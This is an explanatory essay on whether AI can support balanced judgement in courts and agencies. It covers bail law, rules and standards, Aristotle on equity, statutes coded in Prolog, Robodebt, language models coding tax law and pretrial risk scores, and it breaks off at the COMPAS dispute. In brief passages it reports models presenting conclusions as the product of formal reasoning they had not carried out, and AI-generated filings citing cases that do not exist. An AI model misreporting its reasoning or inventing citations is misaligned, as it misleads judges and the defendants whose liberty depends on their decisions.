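# Whether AI can support balanced human judgement in courts, elections and other high-stakes social decisions

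## What balanced judgement requires and what AI systems are asked to do

Courts, election offices and welfare agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in some of their work. One system estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and another drafts text for a judge to correct. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, cites surveys suggesting that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. Official decisions can take away people's liberty, income or vote, and the public expects whoever makes them to use balanced judgement, which gives due weight to the rules, the facts, the particular circumstances and the people affected. Whether AI can support such judgement, or even supply it, depends on what balanced judgement consists of, and an ordinary bail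 hearing contains most of its parts.

### A bail hearing

In an invented case in England, the police have charged a thirty-year-old woman with burgling a house. She has an earlier conviction for theft, missed a court date two years ago, and is the only carer of her six-year-old son. The prosecutor wants her kept in custody until the trial. Her lawyer asks for bail, which means release in the meantime.

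The magistrates start from a right to bail and must release her without conditions unless one of the exceptions in the Bail Act applies, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Bail* guidance explains. Part of their task is following rules that a clerk could apply. They check whether she is eighteen or over, whether a court can imprison someone for this offence, and whether she was already on bail on the date of the burglary. The answers determine which paragraphs of the Act govern her case.

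Other facts are harder to establish, such as why she missed the earlier hearing, whether there is a grandmother who could take the boy, and how strong the evidence is that she was in the house at all. The court has to look for this information, and under Schedule 1 to the *Bail Act 1976* it may even refuse bail because there has been too little time to gather enough of it. In American federal law, the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) requires "clear and convincing evidence" for the facts behind a judge's finding that no conditions of release would keep the public safe.

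The main exception to the English right to bail depends on a forecast. The court may refuse bail if it has substantial grounds for believing that the woman would fail to turn up, commit an offence or interfere with witnesses. This exception does not apply where there is no real prospect that she will go straight to prison if convicted. Since March 2026 there has also been a presumption that courts will suspend prison sentences of twelve months or less. The magistrates therefore have to guess at her sentence before she has been tried. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that the "no real prospect" test is not met merely because a prison term is very unlikely.

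The magistrates must then weigh the seriousness of the offence, her character and community ties, her conduct on earlier bail, the strength of the evidence and anything else, so far as each seems relevant. The Act assigns no weights to these factors when the defendant is an adult. Section 44 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* has added to the list whether a defendant is pregnant, is the primary carer for another person, or has been a victim of domestic abuse. Courts could already consider these circumstances, as the Ministry of Justice's *Circular No. 2026/01* (2026) acknowledges, but listing them is meant to help ensure that they do.

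The son might count as evidence, because a mother with a child at school is perhaps less likely to run. Or he might count in his own right, because custody would take away his only carer, however his mother would have behaved on bail. The American statute lists "family ties" among the information bearing on whether a defendant will appear and whether the public will be safe, so there the boy matters mainly as evidence. The English list also formally belongs to the decision about risk. Yet pregnancy is weak evidence about absconding, and it is hard to see why Parliament named it unless it also wanted courts to consider the harm of custody. That is an inference from the list, and the circular does not say so. The difference matters for any system that works from data, because a statistical forecast can use the boy as a predictor but does not take into account the harm the decision would do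 to him.

Even if the magistrates do find substantial grounds, the Act provides only that they "need not" grant bail. They may still release her.

A court has to hear the defendant before deciding whether to detain her. In an American federal detention hearing, she may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's witnesses. In England, section 5 of the Bail Act requires magistrates in many cases to certify that they heard full argument before refusing bail. A hearing brings out facts that are not in the file and lets the defendant answer the people who may lock her up. The victim also has something at stake, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider the victim's views before they ask for custody.

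Finally, the magistrates must give reasons if they refuse bail, attach conditions to it, or release the defendant over the prosecutor's objection. In practice, lay magistrates referred to the legal framework in less than a third of their bail decisions, according to figures published by Mountford Chambers, a group of barristers. When decision-makers did mention the Act, they set out its exceptions and tied them to the facts only 19.5% of the time. Any comparison between AI and human magistrates should use this practice as the baseline, rather than an ideal.

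### Rules, standards and discretion

Bail law combines two kinds of legal norm, rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance which facts lead to which result. Shiffrin (2010) uses a definition in which a rule demands a determinate response to "delimited triggering facts". A standard, such as "reasonable care" or "drive carefully", leaves the weighing to the decision-maker. In the bail case, the age of eighteen is part of a rule and "substantial grounds" is part of a standard.

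Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Kaplow treated this as separate from how complicated a law is. A tax code can run to thousands of pages and still consist mostly of rules, while the two-word instruction "drive carefully" is a standard. The distinction matters for computers because length is not a great obstacle to them, but applying a standard requires somebody or something to supply the missing content.

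Rules are precise and transparent, and people can plan around them. But a rule also applies to some cases it should leave alone and misses others it should cover. Shiffrin accepts that rules have these advantages but holds that the vagueness of standards is often a virtue. The bail hearing lends her view some support, because a court deciding whether there are substantial grounds for fearing that the woman will abscond has to consider her individually.

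Discretion is the room the law leaves a decision-maker to choose between lawful outcomes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several kinds, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has to judge who they are, but the order still binds him. If he is ordered only to pick five men, nothing from above guides his choice, though his comrades can still call it foolish. A baseball umpire has another kind of discretion, because his call stands even when he is wrong.

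Magistrates deciding bail mostly resemble the sergeant looking for experience, because the Act sets the question and they must judge the answer. They lack the umpire's finality, since a defendant refused bail can apply to the Crown Court. The words "need not" give them a little of the freedom of the man picking any five. Someone who objects to giving a machine "discretion" could be objecting to its judgement, its finality or its freedom to choose, and these are different objections. Finality is easy to remove by allowing an appeal, but it is much harder to stop a system from exercising judgement when it has to apply a standard.

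### Why general rules misfire

A different problem arises when the law leaves no room for discretion and leads to the wrong decision. Suppose Parliament had banned bail for everyone who had missed a court date in the past three years. The woman missed hers because her son was in hospital. The ban would plainly cover her, but applying it would be unjust.

The classic treatment is Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle asks why equity seems to differ from justice if both are good. He answers that equity is a kind of justice that corrects legal justice. All law is universal, but about some matters no universal statement is correct, so the lawmaker relies on what is usually true, knowing that this will lead to errors. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for these errors, because they arise from the variety of human affairs. When a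 law's general wording gives the wrong result, the right course is to fill the gap as the lawmaker would have done had he been present and known of the case. Aristotle compares a decision fitted to the facts in this way to the lead measuring rule used by builders on the island of Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

Equity in this sense, correcting a general rule where applying it would be unjust, is narrower than mercy. The judge asks what the lawmaker would have said about the case, so the correction stays tied to the purpose of the law. A magistrate who released the woman because he liked her face would not be doing equity. According to *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, legal justice is only the kind suited to the business of law and falls short of absolute justice. Equity makes up part of the shortfall, so it does not stand above justice as such. Aristotle also treats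 equity as a trait of character. The equitable person takes less than his share even when the law is on his side, and it is not obvious that a procedure could do the same.

Lawmakers often write exceptions into the rules. The 2026 amendment took a circumstance that courts were already free to consider and named it in the statute, and for child defendants the Bail Act already makes allowance for missing a hearing with reasonable cause. But each exception is itself a general statement, and if Aristotle is right, it too will sometimes give the wrong result. It may be unclear, for example, whether "primary carer" covers a father who shares the week equally with his former wife, or a grandmother who does all the caring but appears on no document. A serious reply is that how often rules go wrong is a matter of fact. A rule that goes wrong in one case in a thousand may do less harm than judges who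 go wrong in one correction out of ten, and the power to correct a rule is also a power to play favourites. Aristotle's argument establishes that some cases will need correcting, but not who would do it best.

### Three kinds of system

The most direct attempt to put law into a machine is to write rules as code. A programmer turns a statute or regulation into conditions and consequences: if the claimant has reached a certain age and has paid contributions for so many years, pay this amount. The system takes facts that someone has already entered in fixed fields, such as a date of birth, an income, or a yes or no, and applies the rule to them in the same way every time. For the woman seeking bail, it could immediately establish that she is an adult facing an imprisonable charge. It could report substantial grounds for refusing her bail only if a person had already entered that conclusion.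 Even plain-looking legal words have borderline cases where it is unclear whether they apply, a feature that legal philosophers call open texture.

A risk score is a number, calculated from past cases, that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. Its developers search the records of earlier defendants for features associated with missed hearings or new arrests, and give each feature a weight. The system then takes the same features for a new defendant, such as her age, convictions and missed court dates, and produces a number or a band such as "low" or "high". The result describes how people who resembled her in those respects behaved. It is relevant to the forecasting part of the hearing and to little else. The court cannot determine from past records, however many it has, how high a risk must be to justify custody.

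A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. It can take in almost anything people can put into words, such as the police statement, the Act, the lawyer's argument or a letter from the boy's school, and produce a summary, a list of points for each side or a complete ruling with reasons. Of the systems described here, only a language model produces something that looks like a whole judgement, and the likeness can mislead. Posner said that models write polished opinions which are hard to tell from a judge's, but that it is unclear whether the reasons in them actually produced the decision. Courts have also received filings in which AI-generated text cited cases that do not exist.

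### Three roles

AI systems built the same way can have different amounts of power over a decision. A system may only prepare material, for instance by summarising the file or finding the relevant paragraphs of the Act. One American appellate judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in writing, though the point turned out not to decide the case. A system has more influence if it recommends an outcome, for instance by printing "detain" or "release" at the top of the bail report. In both roles the system is a decision aid, because a human makes the decision and answers for it. The human can also go against the recommendation, which is called an override. A system that decides is different in kind, because its output takes effect without anyone's agreement. Posner thinks AI adjudication could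 first become established in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform.

These roles are easier to separate in theory than in a busy courthouse. A summary that leaves out the son helps decide the case, even though it is officially only preparation. A recommendation that nobody has time to examine is effectively a decision. In *‘Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off’*, the lawyer Demetrius Floudas calls it fantasy to suppose that one person could properly audit thousands of machine rulings a day. He predicts that such oversight will become rubber-stamping, and draws a parallel with social media moderation. Researchers have measured what officials do with machine advice.

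### The two questions and the main positions

People disagree about whether systems that work from rules and data can reach a balanced judgement at all. Some think they can and point to the consistency of machines, citing Posner's experiments, in which language models applied the law more strictly than human judges did. Others hold that judging needs capacities that only people have. In Floudas's version of this view, magistrates weigh evidence for its "moral resonance" as well as its probability and draw on lived experience, a practical wisdom he calls *phronesis*, after Aristotle. A third group would answer separately for each part of a judgement, and might trust a machine to make forecasts but leave the weighing to people.

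The other question is whether AI systems should only assist a human who decides, and have no emotional or social competence of their own. There are roughly three positions on the first part. Some people would replace most judges with AI. At a 2025 event on language models and law, Floudas met developers who expected human judges to remain only in a supreme court, supervising AI systems in the lower courts. Many more people want AI only to assist judges. Posner predicts something like this, with judges relying on AI without always saying so, and he wants a human to decide when a case could go either way. Others would keep AI out of judging altogether, a position likely to appeal to anyone who believes that a court's legitimacy rests on human conscience and empathy. Floudas takes that belief seriously but does not ask for a ban. He wants universities to design and stress-test experimental systems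 before backlogs force courts to adopt untested ones.

Emotional competence is the ability to recognise people's feelings and respond to them fittingly, whether or not the one responding feels anything. People disagree about it along different lines. Someone who wants a human to decide may see no use for it in the machine, since the magistrate can notice that the woman is frightened. But if a system is going to interview her, or explain to her why she is not going home to her son, it may treat her badly if it lacks this ability, and may win more of her trust than it deserves if it has it.

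## Legal rules written as computer code

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) broke down most of a 1981 Act on British citizenship into conditions, exceptions and conclusions that a computer could apply. They used Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The whole Act came to roughly 500 rules, but the demonstration version ran only about 150 of them because computers of the time had too little memory.

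### Running one person through the Act

Three of the rules, in plain words, are:

- A person born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983, the day the Act took effect, becomes a British citizen at birth if at least one parent is then a citizen or settled in the country (section 1(1)).
- Someone who held the older status of "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies" just before that day, and had the right to live in the UK, became a British citizen on that day unless an exception applies (section 11).
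- A person who has acquired citizenship still has it on a later date if they are alive and have not renounced it or lost it in the meantime.

In the team's example, a user wants to know whether a boy named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion, finding a rule that would establish it and testing that rule's conditions. The user states that Peter is alive and was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, so the program next tests the condition about his parents. His father, William, was born in the UK in 1952, too early to become a citizen under section 1(1). The program tries other routes, and the user confirms that on 31 December 1982 William had the older status and the right to live in the UK. Nothing shows that the exception applies, so William became a citizen the next day and Peter became one at birth. Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship,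 so the program answers yes. If the user types "how", the program prints the rules and facts behind the answer.

The program handles exceptions by treating whatever it cannot establish as false. This usually works, but it can produce badly wrong results when information is missing. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple coding of this section finds no qualifying parent, treats that as proof that there was none, and denies the baby the citizenship that the Act requires. Sergot and colleagues avoided this problem by making the program prompt the user for the missing information.

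The team dealt with discretion in a similar way. One clause lets a government minister extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the minister has decided to extend the limit. The code can therefore only apply a decision the minister has already made.

### What counts as a vehicle

The Act also uses phrases it does not define, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". The team therefore let the program return qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", so someone still has to judge his character.

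Even ordinary nouns can cause this difficulty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who made the term "open texture" familiar in *The Concept of Law* (1961), illustrated it with a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A programmer can easily write "entry is forbidden if the object is a vehicle", but the program cannot apply the rule to a mobility scooter until someone has decided whether it counts as a vehicle. A programmer who adds a list of vehicles makes that decision, perhaps years before anyone arrives on a scooter and probably without the authority to make it.

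Lon Fuller, Hart's critic, imagined a group that wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so a better definition of "vehicle" would not help. To see why the ban should perhaps not apply, a person has to consider its purpose. This is Aristotle's problem of a general rule that gives the wrong result in a particular case, and writing the rule as code does not solve it.

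People who encode the same law can also produce different programs. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that legally trained coders working on the Australian Copyright Act diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. It also cites a study of Italian electoral law in which applying competing readings to the 2022 election data produced different sets of elected deputies.

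### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a simple calculation that was wrong, even though it involved no hard question about the meaning of a word. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. The system compared the fortnightly income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, if this suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

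The comparison relied on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights.

| Period | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
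| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$13,000 of earnings. The size of the false debt depends on how the benefit falls as earnings rise. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, so earning A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it to zero. The system would bill her for 13 fortnights of benefit, or A$6,500, even though she owes nothing.

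Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are particularly unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. In her final report of July 2023, quoted by SBS, Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and that it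 reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake. Automation repeated it at scale and removed the person who might have noticed it, perhaps by looking at a payslip. Both Robodebt and the nationality program ran into missing facts. The nationality program prompted the user for them, while Robodebt filled in the missing fortnightly earnings with an assumption and sent out a bill.

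### Language models as coders

Several projects have turned law into code with much more care. Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, keeps their structure of general rules and exceptions. According to Bae, a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another coding project. Mlang, which runs the French income tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. PolicyEngine's developers maintain US tax rules by hand and check them against an established tax calculator.

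Writing legal rules as code is slow and expensive. The US tax agency's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build (Han, Takashima and colleagues, *Law And Order*, 2026). Researchers have therefore tried using language models to do the work.

Early results were poor. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and Trivedi, 2025) tested how well models translate US tax law into software. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had worst-case pass rates of 9% to 15%, and a team of smaller models working in different roles reached 45%. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gave models the text of tax statutes and 100 invented cases. OpenAI's o3 got 44 cases wrong when it worked out the tax directly. When it wrote a Prolog program for each case instead, it got 15 wrong, and another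 10 programs gave no usable answer. Writing programs also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 13, but left 34 cases unanswered. That may be preferable, because an unanswered case can go to a human adviser. However, the dataset's creators had edited the statutes to remove ambiguity, so the test left out much of what makes legal coding hard.

A faulty program may fail to run, which alerts the user, or it may run normally and return a wrong answer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models on difficult cases and found many programs of the second kind. The best score on its hardest tax calculations was 44.4%. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a finding that 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were valid Catala code, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because valid code can still encode the law incorrectly.

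Newer models do much better on suitable material. Han and colleagues had them write programs from US tax forms and their instructions, then tested the programs on returns written by accountants. The table shows the share of returns with at least one error when the model wrote the program in a single attempt.

| Model | Tax year 2024 | Tax year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8% | 47.5% |
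| GPT-5.5 | 70.6% | 82.5% |

After a round of automatic testing and repair, GPT-6's programs reached 100% for 2025 as well. Without a program, GPT-6 computed only 66% of the 2025 returns correctly, even with web search. These results are impressive, but tax forms are an easy case because officials have already interpreted the statute and reduced it to numbered lines. The test returns also covered only about 73% of the branches in the code, so mistakes affecting unusual taxpayers could remain. Even a small error can affect many returns. In one program by GPT-5.5, a mistake in the line that calculates the refund made every return with a refund due wrong.

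Bae's results suggest that testing a program against a researcher's own coding of the law can overstate its accuracy. He studied whether Korean companies legally counted as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given exactly the provisions it needed, wrote programs that agreed with Bae's coding of the law in 98.9% of cases, but with the status the companies had disclosed in only 89.0%. Bae is not a lawyer, and his code leaves out rules about company ownership, which seems to explain about a third of the disagreements in a sample. Some companies may also have misreported their status. Even so, an 11% disagreement rate would matter to an agency awarding subsidies, and comparing the programs only with Bae's code would have missed most of it.

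Formal logic can expose assumptions that lawyers make without noticing. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined examples in which a statement supposedly followed from a clause in a confidentiality agreement. In 71 of them, the statement followed only with an unstated assumption. For example, a duty to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed" restricts the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated such clauses into logic for a separate program to solve, 25.5% of the answers were wrong. Some models also presented conclusions as the result of formal reasoning they had not carried out.

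### Decisions that suit code

Code suits decisions in which the law attaches a fixed result to facts that officials can establish reliably, such as calculating a pension from a contribution record or working out the last day for an appeal. It is much less suitable when the outcome depends on an evaluation. Bae gives a case from Germany, where hospitals need a minimum number of certain procedures to keep performing them, but insurers may contest a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64% in data covering four years. A program can compare a hospital's numbers with the threshold, but it cannot encode whether an insurer's doubts are justified.

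Many decisions combine both kinds of question. A program can do the arithmetic and apply the settled conditions, as long as it stops and refers the case to an official when it reaches a term that requires judgement, such as "good character". It also has to stop when a fact is missing.

Defenders of coded law reply that its rigidity is a strength. People can predict what a clear program will do, and anyone with access to it can test it on thousands of cases before it affects anybody. Sergot and colleagues argued that coding a bill could help the people drafting it, and their work exposed a gap in the Nationality Act. The Act makes an abandoned baby a citizen because its parents are unknown, but it does not cover cases where the parents are later found and neither was a citizen or settled in the UK. Checking can also catch human coders' mistakes. When Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of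 model-written code with a human-written reference, they found six errors by the model and one in the reference. The reference error gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of $200,000.

The defenders are right that errors in code are easier to demonstrate than errors in an official's private judgement. One worked example is enough to refute income averaging. But according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging while Australia's scheme was running. The government still kept raising debts solely on that basis until November 2019. Being able to check a program protects people only if someone has the power and the duty to stop it when a check finds an error.

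## How risk scores are calculated and what they leave out

Judges in many American counties have a risk score to help them with the forecasting part of a bail hearing. The calculation is usually simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods. They could identify only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

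### Scoring one defendant

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent American tool with a public scoring sheet. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the charity and its research partners searched 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and kept the nine factors that best predicted three outcomes: missing a hearing, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for violence. The researchers set the points using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same. They then rounded the results, partly to make scoring easier, as one of them told Stanford Law School (2019).

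The table gives the points from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). On the sheet, "any earlier conviction" is a combination of two other factors, so the table has ten rows.

| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
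| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

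The system converts each of the first two totals to its own scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. It flags a defendant for violence if the third total is 4 or more.

Suppose police in an American county had arrested the woman from the bail hearing. She is thirty and charged with burglary, and has no other charges pending. Her one earlier conviction, for theft, counts here as a misdemeanor (a less serious offence), and she did not go to jail for it. She missed one hearing, 23 months ago.

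- **Missed hearing:** she gets 1 point for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. Her total of 3 converts to a score of 4 out of 6.
- **New arrest:** she gets 1 point for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing. Her total of 2 converts to a score of 2 out of 6.
- **New violent arrest:** she gets 1 point for the conviction, so there is no flag.

In practice, agencies must do this sum by computer, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error. It also forbids combining the three results into one.

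Small facts can change the scores. If the woman had missed her hearing 25 months ago, she would get 1 point for it, and her first score would be 3. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) compared scores with outcomes in 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. About 27% of defendants who scored 3 missed court, compared with about 37% of those who scored 4. A two-month difference in the date of her missed hearing would therefore put her in a group with a lower rate of missed court dates, even if nothing else about her changed, although most people in both groups came to court.

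The violence flag also depends on which offences are defined locally as violent. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists first-degree burglary as a violent offence in Multnomah County, Oregon. If that was the woman's charge, she would have 3 points towards the flag there, and a pending charge for shoplifting would be enough to flag her.

### What cannot enter the sum

The woman missed her hearing because her son was in hospital. The scoring sheet has no place for this, so she gets the same 2 points as somebody who fled the state. It also leaves out the grandmother who could take the boy, the strength of the burglary evidence, the victim's views, and the harm that detaining her would do to her son. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) limits the factors to a defendant's adult record, so childhood offences are left out too.

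Some of these gaps are deliberate. The developers left out race, ethnicity and geography, and San Luis Obispo County Probation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2021) notes that unemployment and homelessness do not affect the score either. Homelessness may well make it harder to get to court, so adding it might improve the forecast, but it would also give people a worse score for being poor.

Some tools also leave out information to save work. Until 2023, Multnomah County used a tool that required staff to ask each defendant three questions in jail, the only part of the process in which the defendant spoke. The interviews limited how many people staff could assess, and judges wanted scores for as many as possible. The county switched to the PSA, which uses existing databases instead of interviews, and could then screen every adult booked into the jail.

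A New Jersey bill introduced in January 2026 would require the state's pretrial risk assessment to consider earlier firearm charges, even those that did not lead to a conviction (BillTrack50, 2026).

Advocates of the PSA reply that the judge supplies whatever is missing. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes the scores as information that judges weigh along with everything else. This division of labour is sensible but difficult in practice. A judge who is already worried by the missed hearing, and becomes more worried on seeing a score of 4, has counted the same hearing twice. When the lawyer explains about the hospital, the judge cannot tell from the score how far to lower it.

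### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually test a risk score by calculating its area under the curve, or AUC. For a score that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

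Two recent local tests of the PSA gave these results:

| Outcome | New Mexico, December 2025 | Multnomah County, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| New arrest | 0.678 | 0.658 |
| New violent arrest (flag) | 0.584 | 0.524 |

The first two scores have some predictive value. In New Mexico, the share of defendants who missed court rose at every step, from 10% of those who scored 1 to about half of those who scored 6. But the scores often rank defendants wrongly, and the ranking was weaker in Multnomah County for people facing felony charges, with AUCs of 0.587 for missed hearings and 0.592 for new arrests. Judges have the most reason to want a reliable forecast in these more serious cases.

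The violence flag is much worse. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged defendants had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of the others, so about nine in ten flagged defendants were not arrested for violence. The county had already chosen to keep the flag out of its reports to judges, and Lovins and Magnuson supported that decision. They recommended keeping the rest of the PSA. Its modest AUC is easier to accept because Multnomah judges use it to set how closely staff monitor released defendants, for example with an extra phone call each month, and not to decide who stays in jail.

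*Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advised the county to limit its use of the missed-hearing score in decisions about services. It also suggested considering a tool with dynamic factors, meaning facts about a person that can change. Almost everything in the PSA concerns a person's past, so finding a job and a reliable babysitter would not change the woman's score.

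The labels that such studies give their results depend on the benchmarks they use. Lovins and Magnuson call an AUC of 0.619, their result for missed hearings among women, "acceptable", but it counts as poor under the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues use. The New Mexico test also provides little evidence about race, because the records did not list race for 64.6% of the defendants.

### Conduct that nobody observes

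A more basic problem limits any test of these scores. A defendant who stays in jail until trial cannot miss a hearing or commit a burglary, so nobody can check whether the forecast about her was right. Severson and colleagues therefore had to exclude people who stayed in custody until trial. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

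Suppose 100 defendants get a risk score of 6. Judges jail 40 of them and release 60, and 30 of the 60 miss court, so the observed rate is 50%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the jailed defendants would have missed court, to 70%, if all of them would have. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

It is risky to assume that the jailed defendants resemble the released ones, because judges see things that are not in the data. For example, judges might release people who have missed several hearings only when a relative comes to court and promises to bring them back. If those people then turned up, a system trained on the records would treat several missed hearings as a sign that a defendant will return. A court that used the system would then badly underestimate the risk that people without such a relative would miss their hearings.

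Release conditions can also make a score look less accurate. If a high score leads officials to monitor people closely and the monitoring works, fewer high-scoring people miss court. Severson and colleagues tried to allow for this by including the level of supervision in a statistical model, and the scores still predicted all three outcomes.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made an influential attempt to deal with the missing outcomes, using bail records from New York City. They circulated the study as a working paper in 2017 and published it in 2018. Their method relied on some judges being more lenient than others. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges should see similar mixes of defendants.

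In a simplified version, each judge sees 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose conduct after release is known, and let an algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people free, the same number the strict judge released, so the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court. They don't have to guess how jailed people would have behaved, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released.

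According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department summary of the working paper, using the algorithm's predictions to choose whom to detain could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%, with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could have cut the jailed population by 42% with no increase in missed court dates. People sometimes quote the 24.7% as a fall in crime in general, which overstates the result.

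These estimates need stronger assumptions than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. Jailing 42% fewer people means releasing many whom judges had detained, and nobody could observe how those people would have behaved if released. The results also come from a simulation in which the algorithm's recommendations are always followed, whereas a real judge would see the prediction and might ignore it.

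The results also don't carry over to the PSA, because Kleinberg's team built a far more complex model, made of many decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether such methods predict crime better than simple ones, and on how algorithms generally compare with human judges. They also point out that judges may have aims other than accurate prediction, such as deterrence. A judge who detains somebody for such a reason has not necessarily made a bad forecast. Some later work still points the same way as the New York result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used newer methods for partly observed outcomes and found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

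### The COMPAS dispute

A score can rank people reasonably well and still be wrong in different ways for different groups. This was the issue in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. It treated scores of 5 and above as "high risk".

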